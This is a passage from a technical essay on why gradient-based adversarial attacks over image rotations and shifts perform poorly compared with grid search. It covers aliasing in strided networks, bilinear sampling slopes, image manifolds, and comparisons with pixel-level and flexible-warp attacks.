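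Some images are misclassified under a far smaller share of transformations. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searched over rotation, shifts and scaling on an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 49 per cent after 8,000 random draws per image and 46 per cent after a grid of 100,000 points. An image with q = 0.001 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being classified correctly on all 8,000 draws, so the images that account for the three-point gap probably have shares well below a thousandth.

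### Newer networks

Later work has mostly plotted the effects of shifts rather than rotations. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. They cut 32 overlapping crops from a picture of a golf ball, each shifted one pixel from the last, and recorded the probability of the label "golf ball". The probability changed drastically from crop to crop, although the ball stayed fully in view. In three more examples, the probability of the true label visibly oscillates as the crop moves. Every dip in this probability is a local maximum of the cross-entropy loss. Each plot covers only one image and varies only one parameter, but together they show the same kind of loss landscape in a network very different from those of 2019.

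Shifman and Weiss also measured how often the predicted label changes on 1,000 ImageNet images shifted by up to nine pixels. DINOv2's label changes for 4.1 per cent of shifts, and 15.8 per cent of images change label for at least one shift. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that an affected image changes label for about a quarter of the shifts on average. The same calculation gives 26 to 29 per cent for ResNet-50, two sizes of ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images. The networks differ much more in how many images are affected, from 14 per cent for the larger ConvNeXt to 35 per cent for OpenCLIP. Training on a huge dataset was evidently not enough to smooth the loss landscape.

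Changing the network's design can do more. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tried 169 whole-pixel shifts, up to six pixels each way, on a transformer called XCiT-Small. The worst shift for each image lowered accuracy from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent. They then rebuilt the network so that its internal signals move smoothly with the image, and the same search lowered accuracy only from 81.8 to 81.3 per cent. Roughness over shifts is therefore a property of the network, not an unavoidable result of moving an image. The test used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge come back at the other, but the rebuilt network also beat the original under more realistic shifts.

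With the original XCiT-Small, they also tried 169 shifts in half-pixel steps, up to three pixels each way. This grid covers a quarter of the area but lowered accuracy almost as far, to 71.3 per cent. The model's prediction may often change with shifts of less than a pixel, or small shifts may be enough to cause errors on most of the vulnerable images. Plotting the loss at finer spacing would distinguish these explanations.

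In some networks the bumps are regular. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, mapped how accuracy changes with horizontal and vertical shifts in small MNIST networks with a pooling layer, which summarises each small block of values as one number. When the blocks are two pixels wide, accuracy peaks at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels. When they are three or four pixels wide, the peaks are three or four pixels apart. The maps average over many images, so they are not loss landscapes in the sense used here, but a pattern that remains after averaging must affect many images at the same shifts.

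Vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. A shift of two pixels changed its answer from yes to no. The probability of the answer swung widely across other small shifts, so the model was not simply undecided between the two. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 6 per cent of this model's answers. For 17 per cent of the images, at least one shift changed the answer. The figures for GPT-4o were 8 and 19 per cent. Both models are now several generations old.

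There is much less evidence about rotation for newer networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees and found that the networks' answers changed even on questions that don't depend on orientation. Steps that wide can't show whether the angles between −30 and 30 degrees that fool a network still form separate intervals.

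## Why does the gradient with respect to an angle or a shift say so little?

Low peaks in the loss stop a gradient attack early. The formula for the gradient helps locate the source of these peaks because it separates the image's contribution from the network's.

Take one pixel of the transformed image, with value Vᵢ. The software reads this value from a spot in the original image, aᵢ columns and bᵢ rows from the centre. When the angle θ changes, the spot moves, so the value changes, and so does the loss. The chain rule multiplies the rates of these changes and adds up the products for all pixels:

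dL/dθ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂Vᵢ) · [(∂Vᵢ/∂aᵢ)·(daᵢ/dθ) + (∂Vᵢ/∂bᵢ)·(dbᵢ/dθ)]

Here ∂L/∂Vᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to that pixel, ∂Vᵢ/∂aᵢ and ∂Vᵢ/∂bᵢ are the slopes of the original image at the spot, and the remaining two terms are the spot's motion. With θ in radians, daᵢ/dθ = bᵢ and dbᵢ/dθ = −aᵢ, so a spot moves at a rate equal to its distance from the centre. If the image shifts to the right without turning, every spot moves left at the same rate, and

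dL/dδu = −Σᵢ (∂L/∂Vᵢ)·(∂Vᵢ/∂aᵢ)

In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, a pixel 16 pixels from the centre moves 0.28 pixels per degree of rotation. If the image brightens by 0.5 per pixel in that direction and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness, this pixel adds 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.028 per degree to the gradient. The gradient is the sum of 3,072 such terms, some positive and some negative, so a gradient near zero may mean that no pixel matters or that many do and their effects cancel out.

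The sum is exact for an infinitely small rotation. For a larger one, it is accurate only while its factors stay roughly constant. Over a few degrees the motion barely changes, but the image slopes and the sensitivities can change a lot.

### Slopes that last less than a pixel

Bilinear sampling computes the image slope from only the nearest pixels. Between two neighbours in a row, the value changes linearly, so the slope is their difference. In two dimensions, Jaderberg and colleagues derive the slope as a weighted average of two such differences. For example, at column 10.3 and row 7.6, the horizontal slope is 0.6 times the difference between columns 11 and 10 in row 8, plus 0.4 times the same difference in row 7.

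A row of stripes, with even columns equal to 0 and odd columns equal to 1, shows how quickly the gradient becomes inaccurate as the position changes. At column 10.3, the value is 0.3 and the slope is +1.

| Distance moved to the right (pixels) | Value predicted from the slope | Actual value | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | +1 |

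After a shift of two pixels, the value predicted from the gradient is more than twice the brightest value in the row, while the actual value is back where it began. In an image 224 pixels wide, a one-degree rotation moves a point that is 112 pixels from the centre by 1.95 pixels. So near the border, one degree is enough to move a spot across a whole stripe and back to the same shade.

Stripes one pixel wide are an extreme case. In a smoothly shaded sky, the same slope may hold for dozens of pixels. The slope is zero where all four neighbours are equal, as in most of the black background of an MNIST digit. A pixel there adds nothing to the sum, even if the edge of a stroke is only two pixels away.

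Most steps of the CIFAR-10 attack by Engstrom and colleagues are small enough for the gradient to predict their effect correctly, since a step of 0.3 degrees moves the middle of each image edge by only 0.08 pixels. The attack still ends at a low local maximum of the loss. Larger steps could help only to a limited extent, because the gradient would no longer be accurate where they land. On ImageNet the steps are already longer, at 0.24 pixels for a shift and up to 0.8 pixels near the edge for a rotation.

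*Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) replaces the bilinear slope with one that covers a wider area. Around each pixel of the transformed image, the method places eight extra points at random, typically about a pixel away. It reads the image at these points, fits a plane to the values by least squares, and uses its tilt as the slope. On the striped row, this fit would average the rises and falls and give a slope much closer to zero, which is a better guide to what happens over several pixels.

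They tested the fitted slopes by aligning images. In one test, they cut out the middle two-thirds of a photograph, moved the cut-out to other positions, and drew arrows showing the direction in which the squared pixel difference fell fastest. The arrows should all point back to the centre. With the fitted slopes, the arrows pointed there from farther away than with bilinear slopes, even when the images kept their full resolution.

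In a second test, Jiang and colleagues ran 80 alignments with random rotations, stretches and shifts. The standard deviation was 45 degrees for the rotations and a tenth of the image's width for the shifts. The fitted slopes again did better at full resolution, with the largest advantage on natural photographs. Spreading the extra points farther apart let alignment succeed from a wider range of starting positions but made the final position less accurate.

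These results show that bilinear gradients reduce the distance over which a gradient search can match two images. Jiang and colleagues did not attack a classifier, so we can only infer that the same defect weakens spatial attacks. This would be easy to test because their sampler can replace the bilinear one without other changes to the attack, although its backward pass takes about two and a half times as long. Their sampler might help less on MNIST, since both samplers gave an error rate of 1.4 per cent when they trained digit classifiers that straighten their own input. They attributed this to the digits' lack of texture.

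### Sharp edges and missing tangents

Edges in an image limit how useful the gradient is, and a better sampler can't remove that limit. All the shifted and rotated versions of an image form a curved surface in the space of images, called the image manifold. A gradient method treats this surface as flat near the current point. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) showed that for ideal images with sharp edges and no pixels, the surface isn't flat at any scale.

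When a straight edge of length ℓ between a black region (0) and a white one (1) moves sideways by δ, an area of ℓδ changes from one value to the other. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is the square root of the summed squared changes, or √(ℓδ). If the shift is a hundred times smaller, the distance is only ten times smaller. The distance per unit of shift is √(ℓ/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so there is no derivative with respect to the shift.

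Blurring the image softens the edge and restores the derivative, but the derivative's direction depends on the amount of blur. For a white disc that moves across the plane, Wakin and colleagues calculated that halving a small blur turns the tangent plane by 26.6 degrees. Each further halving turns it again, into directions that the earlier planes did not contain, and the planes never converge.

Digital images have a smallest scale, the pixel, and Wakin and colleagues note that the turning stops there. With bilinear sampling, moving a vertical edge by a fraction δ of a pixel changes ℓ pixels by δ each. The distance between the original and shifted images is √ℓ·δ, which is proportional to the shift, so the derivative exists. Beyond one pixel, the distance grows with the square root of the shift. For a shift of ten pixels, extrapolating from the derivative gives a distance of 10√ℓ, but the true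 distance is about 3.2√ℓ.

The location of those changes also matters. A ten-pixel shift changes ten columns of the image, but at the start the slope is non-zero in only one of them. The chain-rule sum therefore multiplies the network's sensitivities in the other nine by zero, even though they help determine whether the full shift raises the loss. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) illustrates the same problem with two images of an object in different positions. A straight line between the images passes through blurred mixtures of them and never shows the object halfway between the two positions.

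A manifold without tangents can still produce a smooth loss. When an edge moves slightly, the loss changes by roughly the distance moved times the sum of the sensitivities along the edge. If the sensitivities vary slowly across the image, that rate holds for many pixels of movement, however sharp the edge is. For example, a loss that depended only on the average brightness of a broad region with soft borders would be smooth over shifts of any image. Edges make the image information in the gradient local, but the loss has many peaks only if the network's sensitivities also differ from pixel to pixel.

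### Why image registration starts with a blur

Researchers in image registration, the task of finding the shift or rotation that lines up two images, met the same difficulty decades before anyone attacked a classifier this way. *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations* (Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen, 2010) plots the matching error between a patch of random noise and a copy shifted three pixels to the right. The error has many local minima between the starting point and the correct shift, and simple gradient descent would get stuck in them.

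The usual remedy is to blur both images heavily and align them, then reduce the blur and align them again from the new position. Blurring spreads an edge over many pixels, so its slope is useful from farther away. Wakin and colleagues tried this on a disc in an image 256 pixels wide, starting from a guess that was 39 pixels off in one direction and 49 in the other. One step at the heaviest blur reduced the errors to 8 and 14 pixels, and a second step, at half that blur, brought both below half a pixel. After two more steps, the errors were less than a thousandth of a pixel.

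Blur can also make the alignment less accurate. Vural and Frossard (2013), in *Analysis of Descent-Based Image Registration*, studied shifts between two images that are both smoothed by a filter. They proved that the area of shifts from which plain descent finds the right alignment grows at least with the square of the filter's size. But if one of the images is noisy, the alignment error also grows, at least in proportion to the filter's size. A coarse-to-fine search therefore starts with heavy blur, so that descent works from a wider range of shifts, and then reduces the blur to improve accuracy.

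Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues blur the image along the transformation by averaging it over a range of shifts or angles, and let the search adjust the range as it goes. They tested this on 1,000 image patches, each 11 pixels wide, with random shifts of up to 5 pixels, rotations by any angle, stretches and skews. For 85 per cent of the patches, the search found a transformation that matched the target with a typical error below 6 per cent of peak brightness.

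An attacker can't simply copy these methods. In registration, blurring both images doesn't change the correct alignment. But a classifier may misclassify a blurred photograph because of the blur, and the angles that fool it on that photograph may not fool it on the sharp one.

The attacker could instead smooth the loss by averaging it over nearby angles and shifts. *Optimization and Learning With Nonlocal Calculus* (Nagaraj, 2021) defines a gradient from differences across a neighbourhood and uses it to recover an unknown shift where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist. But in an attack, each point in the neighbourhood requires a forward pass, and 31 passes already cover the rotation grid. Averaging can also hide the angles the attacker is looking for, because a four-degree interval that fools the model nearly disappears in an average over twenty degrees.

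### Layers that skip positions

The sensitivities in the sum depend on the network. Most convolutional networks have layers with a stride, which compute their output only at every second position, or even fewer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain how this makes the result depend on exactly where an object lies. Without strides, each layer's outputs should shift with the image and their total should stay the same, because the network applies the same filters at every position.

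In their example, one row contains a single bright pixel, and a second row is the same but with the pixel one place to the left. The network blurs each row, keeps every second value, then sets values below 5 to zero.

| Stage | First row | Row shifted by one pixel | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
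| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

A feature that is absent for one position of the pixel is strongly present for the next. The cause is aliasing, distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a signal's finest detail. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of that detail. Blurring before the stride would prevent this in a purely linear network. In this example, the blur keeps the totals equal, but the nonlinear threshold then makes them differ.

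Strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined stride is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. They also report that Zhang (2019) confirmed that invariance returns when the shift is an exact multiple of the combined stride.

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's prediction on ImageNet photographs. They applied a fixed shift to each image rather than searching for a harmful one. Across three common architectures, the prediction changed for 5 to 14 per cent of ordinary crops, and for 11 to 29 per cent of photographs that were shrunk and placed on a black background. When they trained simple classifiers on a network's early layers, the predictions changed less than 5 per cent of the time. The rate rose with depth, as one would expect if the damage accumulates over successive strides.

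Their most telling experiment removes the strides. On CIFAR-10, a small network without any subsampling reached about the same accuracy as its ordinary counterpart, around 80 per cent, and whole-pixel shifts of an image on a black background left its output unchanged. The photographs had the same sharp edges for both networks. Edges alone therefore can't produce a rough loss over whole-pixel shifts. (Between whole pixels, bilinear sampling blurs the image, so the loss can still vary there.)

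Aliasing explains only part of the ordinary networks' sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer on photographs that closely resembled the training images, but changed it nearly 30 per cent of the time on the least typical ones. Training can evidently teach a network to tolerate shifts of familiar pictures without removing the aliasing. Networks with a blur added before each stride still changed their answer about 15 per cent of the time on small photographs placed on a black background.

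Vision transformers also have a stride, because they cut the image into patches. Michaeli and Soudry compared two fixes on the transformer XCiT-Nano. Adaptive polyphase sampling chooses which positions a layer keeps based on the image's content, so the kept positions shift with the image. Their own redesign filters out overly fine detail before each reduction in resolution and treats the nonlinear steps similarly.

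| XCiT-Nano, cyclic shifts | Accuracy without shifts (%) | Worst whole-pixel shift (%) | Worst shift on the half-pixel grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Alias-free redesign | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Choosing positions adaptively solves the problem for whole-pixel shifts, but accuracy drops by 5.5 points when shifts can also be fractions of a pixel, compared with only one point for the redesign. This is good evidence that aliasing causes much of the roughness in this transformer, though the redesign also changes other parts, including the attention layers that produce the final answer.

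Removing aliasing helps less with more realistic shifts, where new content enters at one side of the picture. Shifman and Weiss tested an earlier alias-free convolutional network on shifts of up to nine pixels. At least one shift changed the network's predicted label on 12 per cent of images, compared with 30 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

None of these experiments includes a gradient attack. They show that the output fluctuates as the image shifts, and we infer that these fluctuations are the peaks where an attack gets stuck. The inference is reasonable for shifts. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found evenly spaced accuracy peaks in small networks, which they attribute to pooling blocks lining up with the image again after each full block width. The inference is weaker for rotations. Azulay and Weiss argue that their analysis extends to smooth transformations in which each part of the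 image shifts separately, and different parts of a rotating image do move by different amounts. But a rotation also turns each part, and a filter that responds to vertical edges responds less to tilted ones. So even without aliasing, a network's loss may still fluctuate as the angle changes.

### Gradient attacks on pixel-robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues attacked pixel-robust networks, which helps to test how much the network's sensitivities matter. Pixel-robust training teaches a network to keep its loss low when many pixels change slightly, so it may also make the sensitivities smaller and less erratic. The test photographs and the bilinear sampler are the same for standard and pixel-robust networks. If erratic sensitivities are a large part of the problem, the gradient attack should come closer to matching grid search on the pixel-robust networks.

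The shares in this table are not in their paper but follow from its accuracies, by the same division as before.

| Classifier, 2019 | Natural (%) | One random draw (%) | Gradient attack (%) | Grid (%) | Share of the grid's effect: gradient | Share of the grid's effect: worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 2.80 | 33% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-robust | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 6.02 | 63% | 82% |
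| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 26.02 | 27% | 35% |
| MNIST, pixel-robust | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 1.20 | 18% | 49% |

The prediction holds on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack's share nearly doubles while that of worst-of-10 hardly changes, so fooling transformations have not simply become easier to find by any method. On the pixel-robust network, accuracy is 25 points lower after the gradient steps than after one random draw, but on the standard network the steps do no better than one draw. The images and the sampler are the same for both networks, so sharp edges and bilinear slopes can't by themselves explain the failure on the standard network. Ten random draws are still the stronger attack on the pixel-robust network, leaving 19.38 per cent accuracy.

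Smoother sensitivities are only one possible reason for the difference. The pixel-robust network misclassifies a fifth of the unmodified images and probably assigns lower probability to the correct class on the rest. Lower probability means a larger cross-entropy gradient, which could help the attack even if the number of peaks stayed the same. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they do not publish gradient sizes or separate loss surfaces for the two networks. The 2017 version of the study gives similar shares, 39 and 60 per cent, but each network's natural accuracy matches the later version's to two decimal places. They are probably the same networks, in which case the earlier figures are not independent confirmation.

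The MNIST results go the other way. Pixel-robust training makes the digits classifier far more vulnerable to the grid and somewhat more vulnerable to random draws, yet the gradient attack's share falls from 27 to 18 per cent. In the main 2017 set of MNIST networks, the share rises from 34 to 40 per cent, and that year's figures also changed sharply when the networks had one extra layer. With only one network of each kind per experiment, differences of this size may come from the particular network rather than its training. The CIFAR-10 gap is much larger, but it also comes from a single pair of networks. Training several networks of each kind and comparing their gradients at neighbouring angles would show whether pixel-robust training makes the slope of the loss hold over a longer distance.

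## Why do gradient attacks succeed on pixel changes and flexible warps?

A single gradient step can ruin an MNIST classifier when every pixel can change. Mądry and colleagues changed each pixel of the test digits by 0.3 in the direction that raises the loss, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent. Results like this gave researchers good reason to trust gradient attacks. By comparison, Engstrom and colleagues' standard MNIST network still had 79.84 per cent accuracy after 200 gradient steps over angle and shift. The two networks differ, but both are small convolutional networks that classify the same digits.

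### The same loss from 100,000 starting points

The loss over thousands of pixels also has many local maxima, so a gradient attack might be expected to end at a high or a low one depending on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for an image lay close together, with no outliers, on both standard and pixel-robust networks. (The paper shows this in histograms and gives no figure for the spread.)

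For the same image, the maxima that different runs reached were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss landscape over angle and shift looks quite different, with many peaks too low to help an attacker.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that any of them found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues accept that gradient searches could miss isolated, much higher maxima, and nobody can run a grid over all the pixels to check. On the pixel-robust MNIST network, one run of 40 steps left 93.2 per cent accuracy and 20 restarts lowered that to 90.4, a small drop compared with the gap between the gradient attack and the grid on rotated and shifted images.

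### Thousands of small gains

Much of the attack's strength over pixels comes from simple addition. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount Δᵢ, the loss changes by about Σ gᵢ·Δᵢ. With a limit of ε on each change, the best choice is Δᵢ = ε·sgn(gᵢ), which makes every term positive:

gain ≈ ε · Σ|gᵢ|

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain why even linear classifiers have adversarial examples. In 2018, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues applied it to deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

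A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual limit on the change to each one is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to each value has a size of 0.025. Changing one value by the full limit then adds less than 0.001 to the loss, but changing all of them, each in the direction that raises the loss, adds 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.025 = 2.4. If the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss rises from 0.1 to 2.5 and the probability falls to 0.08. With ten classes, a label with a probability below 0.1 can't be the most likely one, so the classifier's answer is wrong.

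Random pixel changes of the same size would achieve almost nothing, because their effects mostly cancel. The typical result is ε × √3,072 × 0.025 = 0.04, which is 55 times smaller than the gradient attack's. So random sampling, which works well for rotations, is nearly useless for pixel changes unless the attacker can make a very large number of tries.

An attacker who can only shift the image can't choose the sign of each pixel's change. The slope of the loss with respect to a shift is the sum of the products gᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is the brightness slope of the image at that pixel. If each sᵢ has a size of 0.1 and a sign unrelated to that of gᵢ, these products mostly cancel too, and the sum is about √3,072 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.14 per pixel of shift. At that rate, raising the loss by 2.4 would take a shift of 17 pixels, but the limit is 3, and the slope may be wrong after one. The vertical shift and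 the angle add only two more terms of this kind. Shifts of two or three pixels do fool real classifiers, so most of the increase in loss must come from changes that the slope at the starting point doesn't predict.

The linear argument for pixels also has limits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with changes of at most 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. Networks with equally large gradients were about equally vulnerable to PGD, however they had been trained, as the argument predicts. But 8/255 is 3.1 per cent of the range, six times as much. With changes of that size, Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of a pixel-robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3 per cent to 56.1 after one gradient step and 45.8 after twenty. One step thus causes three quarters of the full attack's drop in accuracy. On their pixel-robust MNIST network, where the limit is 0.3, it causes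 only a third. PGD achieves the rest by recomputing the gradient after each step.

The number of pixels matters less than the formula implies, because the slopes usually shrink as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for common networks before training, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of inputs. They found the same pattern in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side, though strong pixel-robust training flattened this growth.

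### Warps with thousands of parameters

Some spatial attacks move every pixel separately, so they have about as many parameters as a pixel attack. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel of the new image its own displacement, which determines where in the original to read its value. That makes 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack minimises the sum of two terms. The first falls as the score of a chosen wrong label catches up with the highest other score. The second keeps the warp smooth by penalising differences in how neighbouring pixels move. The attack computes gradients through bilinear sampling and searches with L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from successive gradients.

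The attack succeeded on 99.95 to 100 per cent of digits on three MNIST networks, and on 99.56 and 98.84 per cent of images on two CIFAR-10 networks. The warps are hard to see. In 2,740 side-by-side comparisons of larger photographs, people picked the warped image as the more realistic one 47 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The penalty discourages uneven movement but sets no firm limit on how far pixels can move, so these success rates, unlike the rotation results, aren't measured against a fixed threat model.

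Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, did set a limit: no pixel may move more than 3 pixels, the same distance that Engstrom and colleagues allow for each shift on MNIST. Let f be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is negative while the answer is right. At each pixel, ADef computes a vector D, the network's sensitivity there multiplied by the slope of the image. It then moves the pixels by

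τ = −f · D / Σ|D|²

This is the smallest displacement, in the least-squares sense, that would bring f to zero if f were linear. ADef smooths the displacements with a Gaussian filter, warps the image, and repeats until the label changes.

D contains the same products that make up the gradient for a rotation. The rotation gradient adds them into one number, so they can cancel, while ADef moves each pixel according to its own products.

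ADef fooled two MNIST networks on 99.85 and 99.51 per cent of the digits they had classified correctly, and two ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, on 98.94 and 99.78 per cent of photographs. It needed four to seven steps on average. The largest displacement of any pixel averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and about 0.6 on ImageNet. The slopes given by bilinear sampling are often still accurate over such distances, so the sampling hampers ADef much less than it hampers the rotation attack.

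### A pixel attack in disguise?

Flexible warps may resemble pixel changes more than rotations. At an edge, reading a value from a slightly different spot can make a pixel much lighter or darker, so an attacker who moves each pixel separately can adjust many brightness values almost independently. Xiao and colleagues found that their attack's displacements concentrate along edges and sometimes point in different directions along the same edge. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that this attack tends to rearrange pixels within small regions, however strong the smoothness penalty, and does not transform the object's shape as a whole.

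When Alaifari and colleagues trained their two MNIST networks against PGD, ADef's success rate fell from over 99 per cent to 6.67 per cent on one and 20.35 per cent on the other. The attack of Xiao and colleagues succeeded only 28 to 50 per cent of the time on networks trained against pixel attacks. Such training gave no protection against the grid of rotations and shifts, and it made the MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues more vulnerable. Flexible warps therefore seem to exploit largely the weakness that training against pixel attacks repairs. The success rates could also be lower because the gradient searches work less well on these networks, which nobody can check against a grid.

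### Number of parameters or size of displacement?

ADef has far more parameters than a rotation and moves the pixels less. Either difference could explain why its gradient is much more useful than a rotation's. Alaifari and colleagues changed both at once when they widened the smoothing filter in their attack on Inception-v3. A wider filter makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the attack can choose fewer movements independently.

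| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success (%) | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12 | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54 | 1.17 | 5.5 |

Without smoothing, the image has 89,401 separate displacements. With the widest filter, by a rough count, only a hundred patches can move independently. The attack then has fewer small gains to add up, so each patch has to move farther, and success falls by almost a third. In some of the additional failures, the attack may have found a warp that fools the network but exceeds the 3-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather strict for smooth warps. So the table doesn't show how often the gradient search itself fails.

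How far each parameter has to move explains the attack's success more directly than the number of parameters does, because the gradient is a poor guide only when the attack has to move farther than the gradient stays accurate. The number of parameters matters indirectly, since it determines how far each one has to move. How far the gradient stays accurate also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, training for robustness to pixel changes brought the gradient attack's results much closer to those of grid search, although the attack still had the same three parameters and limits.

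### Does low dimension make the peaks harder to escape?

Engstrom and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the low dimension of the problem "seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle". This is a conjecture, since they did not compare transformations with different numbers of parameters.

Intuitively, more parameters give a search more ways to escape a low peak. Suppose that, at a point where the slope is zero, the loss has a one-half probability of curving downwards along each parameter, independently. With three parameters, it curves downwards along all of them one time in eight. With 3,072 parameters, this practically never happens, so some direction almost always leads up.

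The restart experiment only partly fits this picture, because it found many separate maxima in a space of thousands of dimensions. The pixel landscape differs in that its maxima are about equally high. The linear argument may explain why. Each run adds up thousands of small gains, and their total may vary little from run to run, just as the share of heads varies little over thousands of coin tosses. Mądry and colleagues did not test this explanation.

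The closest test restricts pixel attacks to a few directions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) chose m random directions in the d-dimensional space of images and searched for the smallest combination of them that changes the label. They proved that, if the boundary between two labels is flat enough, this change is about √(d/m) times as large in ℓ2 distance as the smallest unrestricted change. For three random directions and a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is √(3,072/3) = 32.

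They tested the formula on four networks with 1,000 images each, using a search that, like ADef, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear. Even when m was a hundredth of d, or about eight directions for MNIST, the changes the search found were on average only 4 to 10 per cent larger than predicted. If low dimension alone trapped gradient searches at poor local maxima, this search should have needed much larger changes than predicted, or failed. So having few parameters is probably not enough to make gradient attacks fail.

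Random directions, however, add faint noise to the image, and the boundary near the original may be almost flat along them, whereas a rotation moves the image along a curved path to a distant point. The theorem also requires a flatter boundary as m/d shrinks. For three directions in a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary would have to be about a thousand times flatter than for an unrestricted change, and the bounds are loose when m is so small.

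Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting it change only a random subset of the pixel values. Success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the share of values PGD could change, as the linear argument predicts. An attacker who can change only a tenth of the values therefore needs ten times the ε. One limited to three of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would need changes 32 times larger than the difference between black and white to match a full attack at ε = 8/255. The researchers had to adjust PGD's step size to the number of values it could change, because some standard choices left the changes well short of the limit ε.

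Much of the work on "low-dimensional" attacks still involves many parameters. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack that fools ImageNet classifiers over 98.6 per cent of the time after changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values. That is about 1 per cent of the image, but over 500 times as many parameters as the three that define a rotation and translation.

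None of these experiments compares a gradient search with a grid or random draws over the same few directions, so the conjecture remains untested for searches with few parameters, such as those over rotations. A direct test would use smooth warps with 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 parameters, hold the largest displacement fixed, and give gradient and random search the same number of passes through the network. If the gradient search did better as parameters were added, the number of parameters would matter independently of displacement. If its performance changed only with the displacement limit, the better explanation would be the distance over which the gradient remains a reliable guide.

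## Can a gradient method that follows the manifold of transformed images do better?

Engstrom and colleagues set limits on the transformation and search within them for the most harmful one. Fawzi and Frossard (2015) set no limits and looked for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's answer. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) tackled the same problem with a gradient search called ManiFool. On handwritten digits, the transformations ManiFool found were on average only 1 to 9 per cent larger than those found by grid search, a much better result than the plain gradient attack's record would suggest. Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on photographs, so it is less clear whether the result holds there.

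### How large is a transformation?

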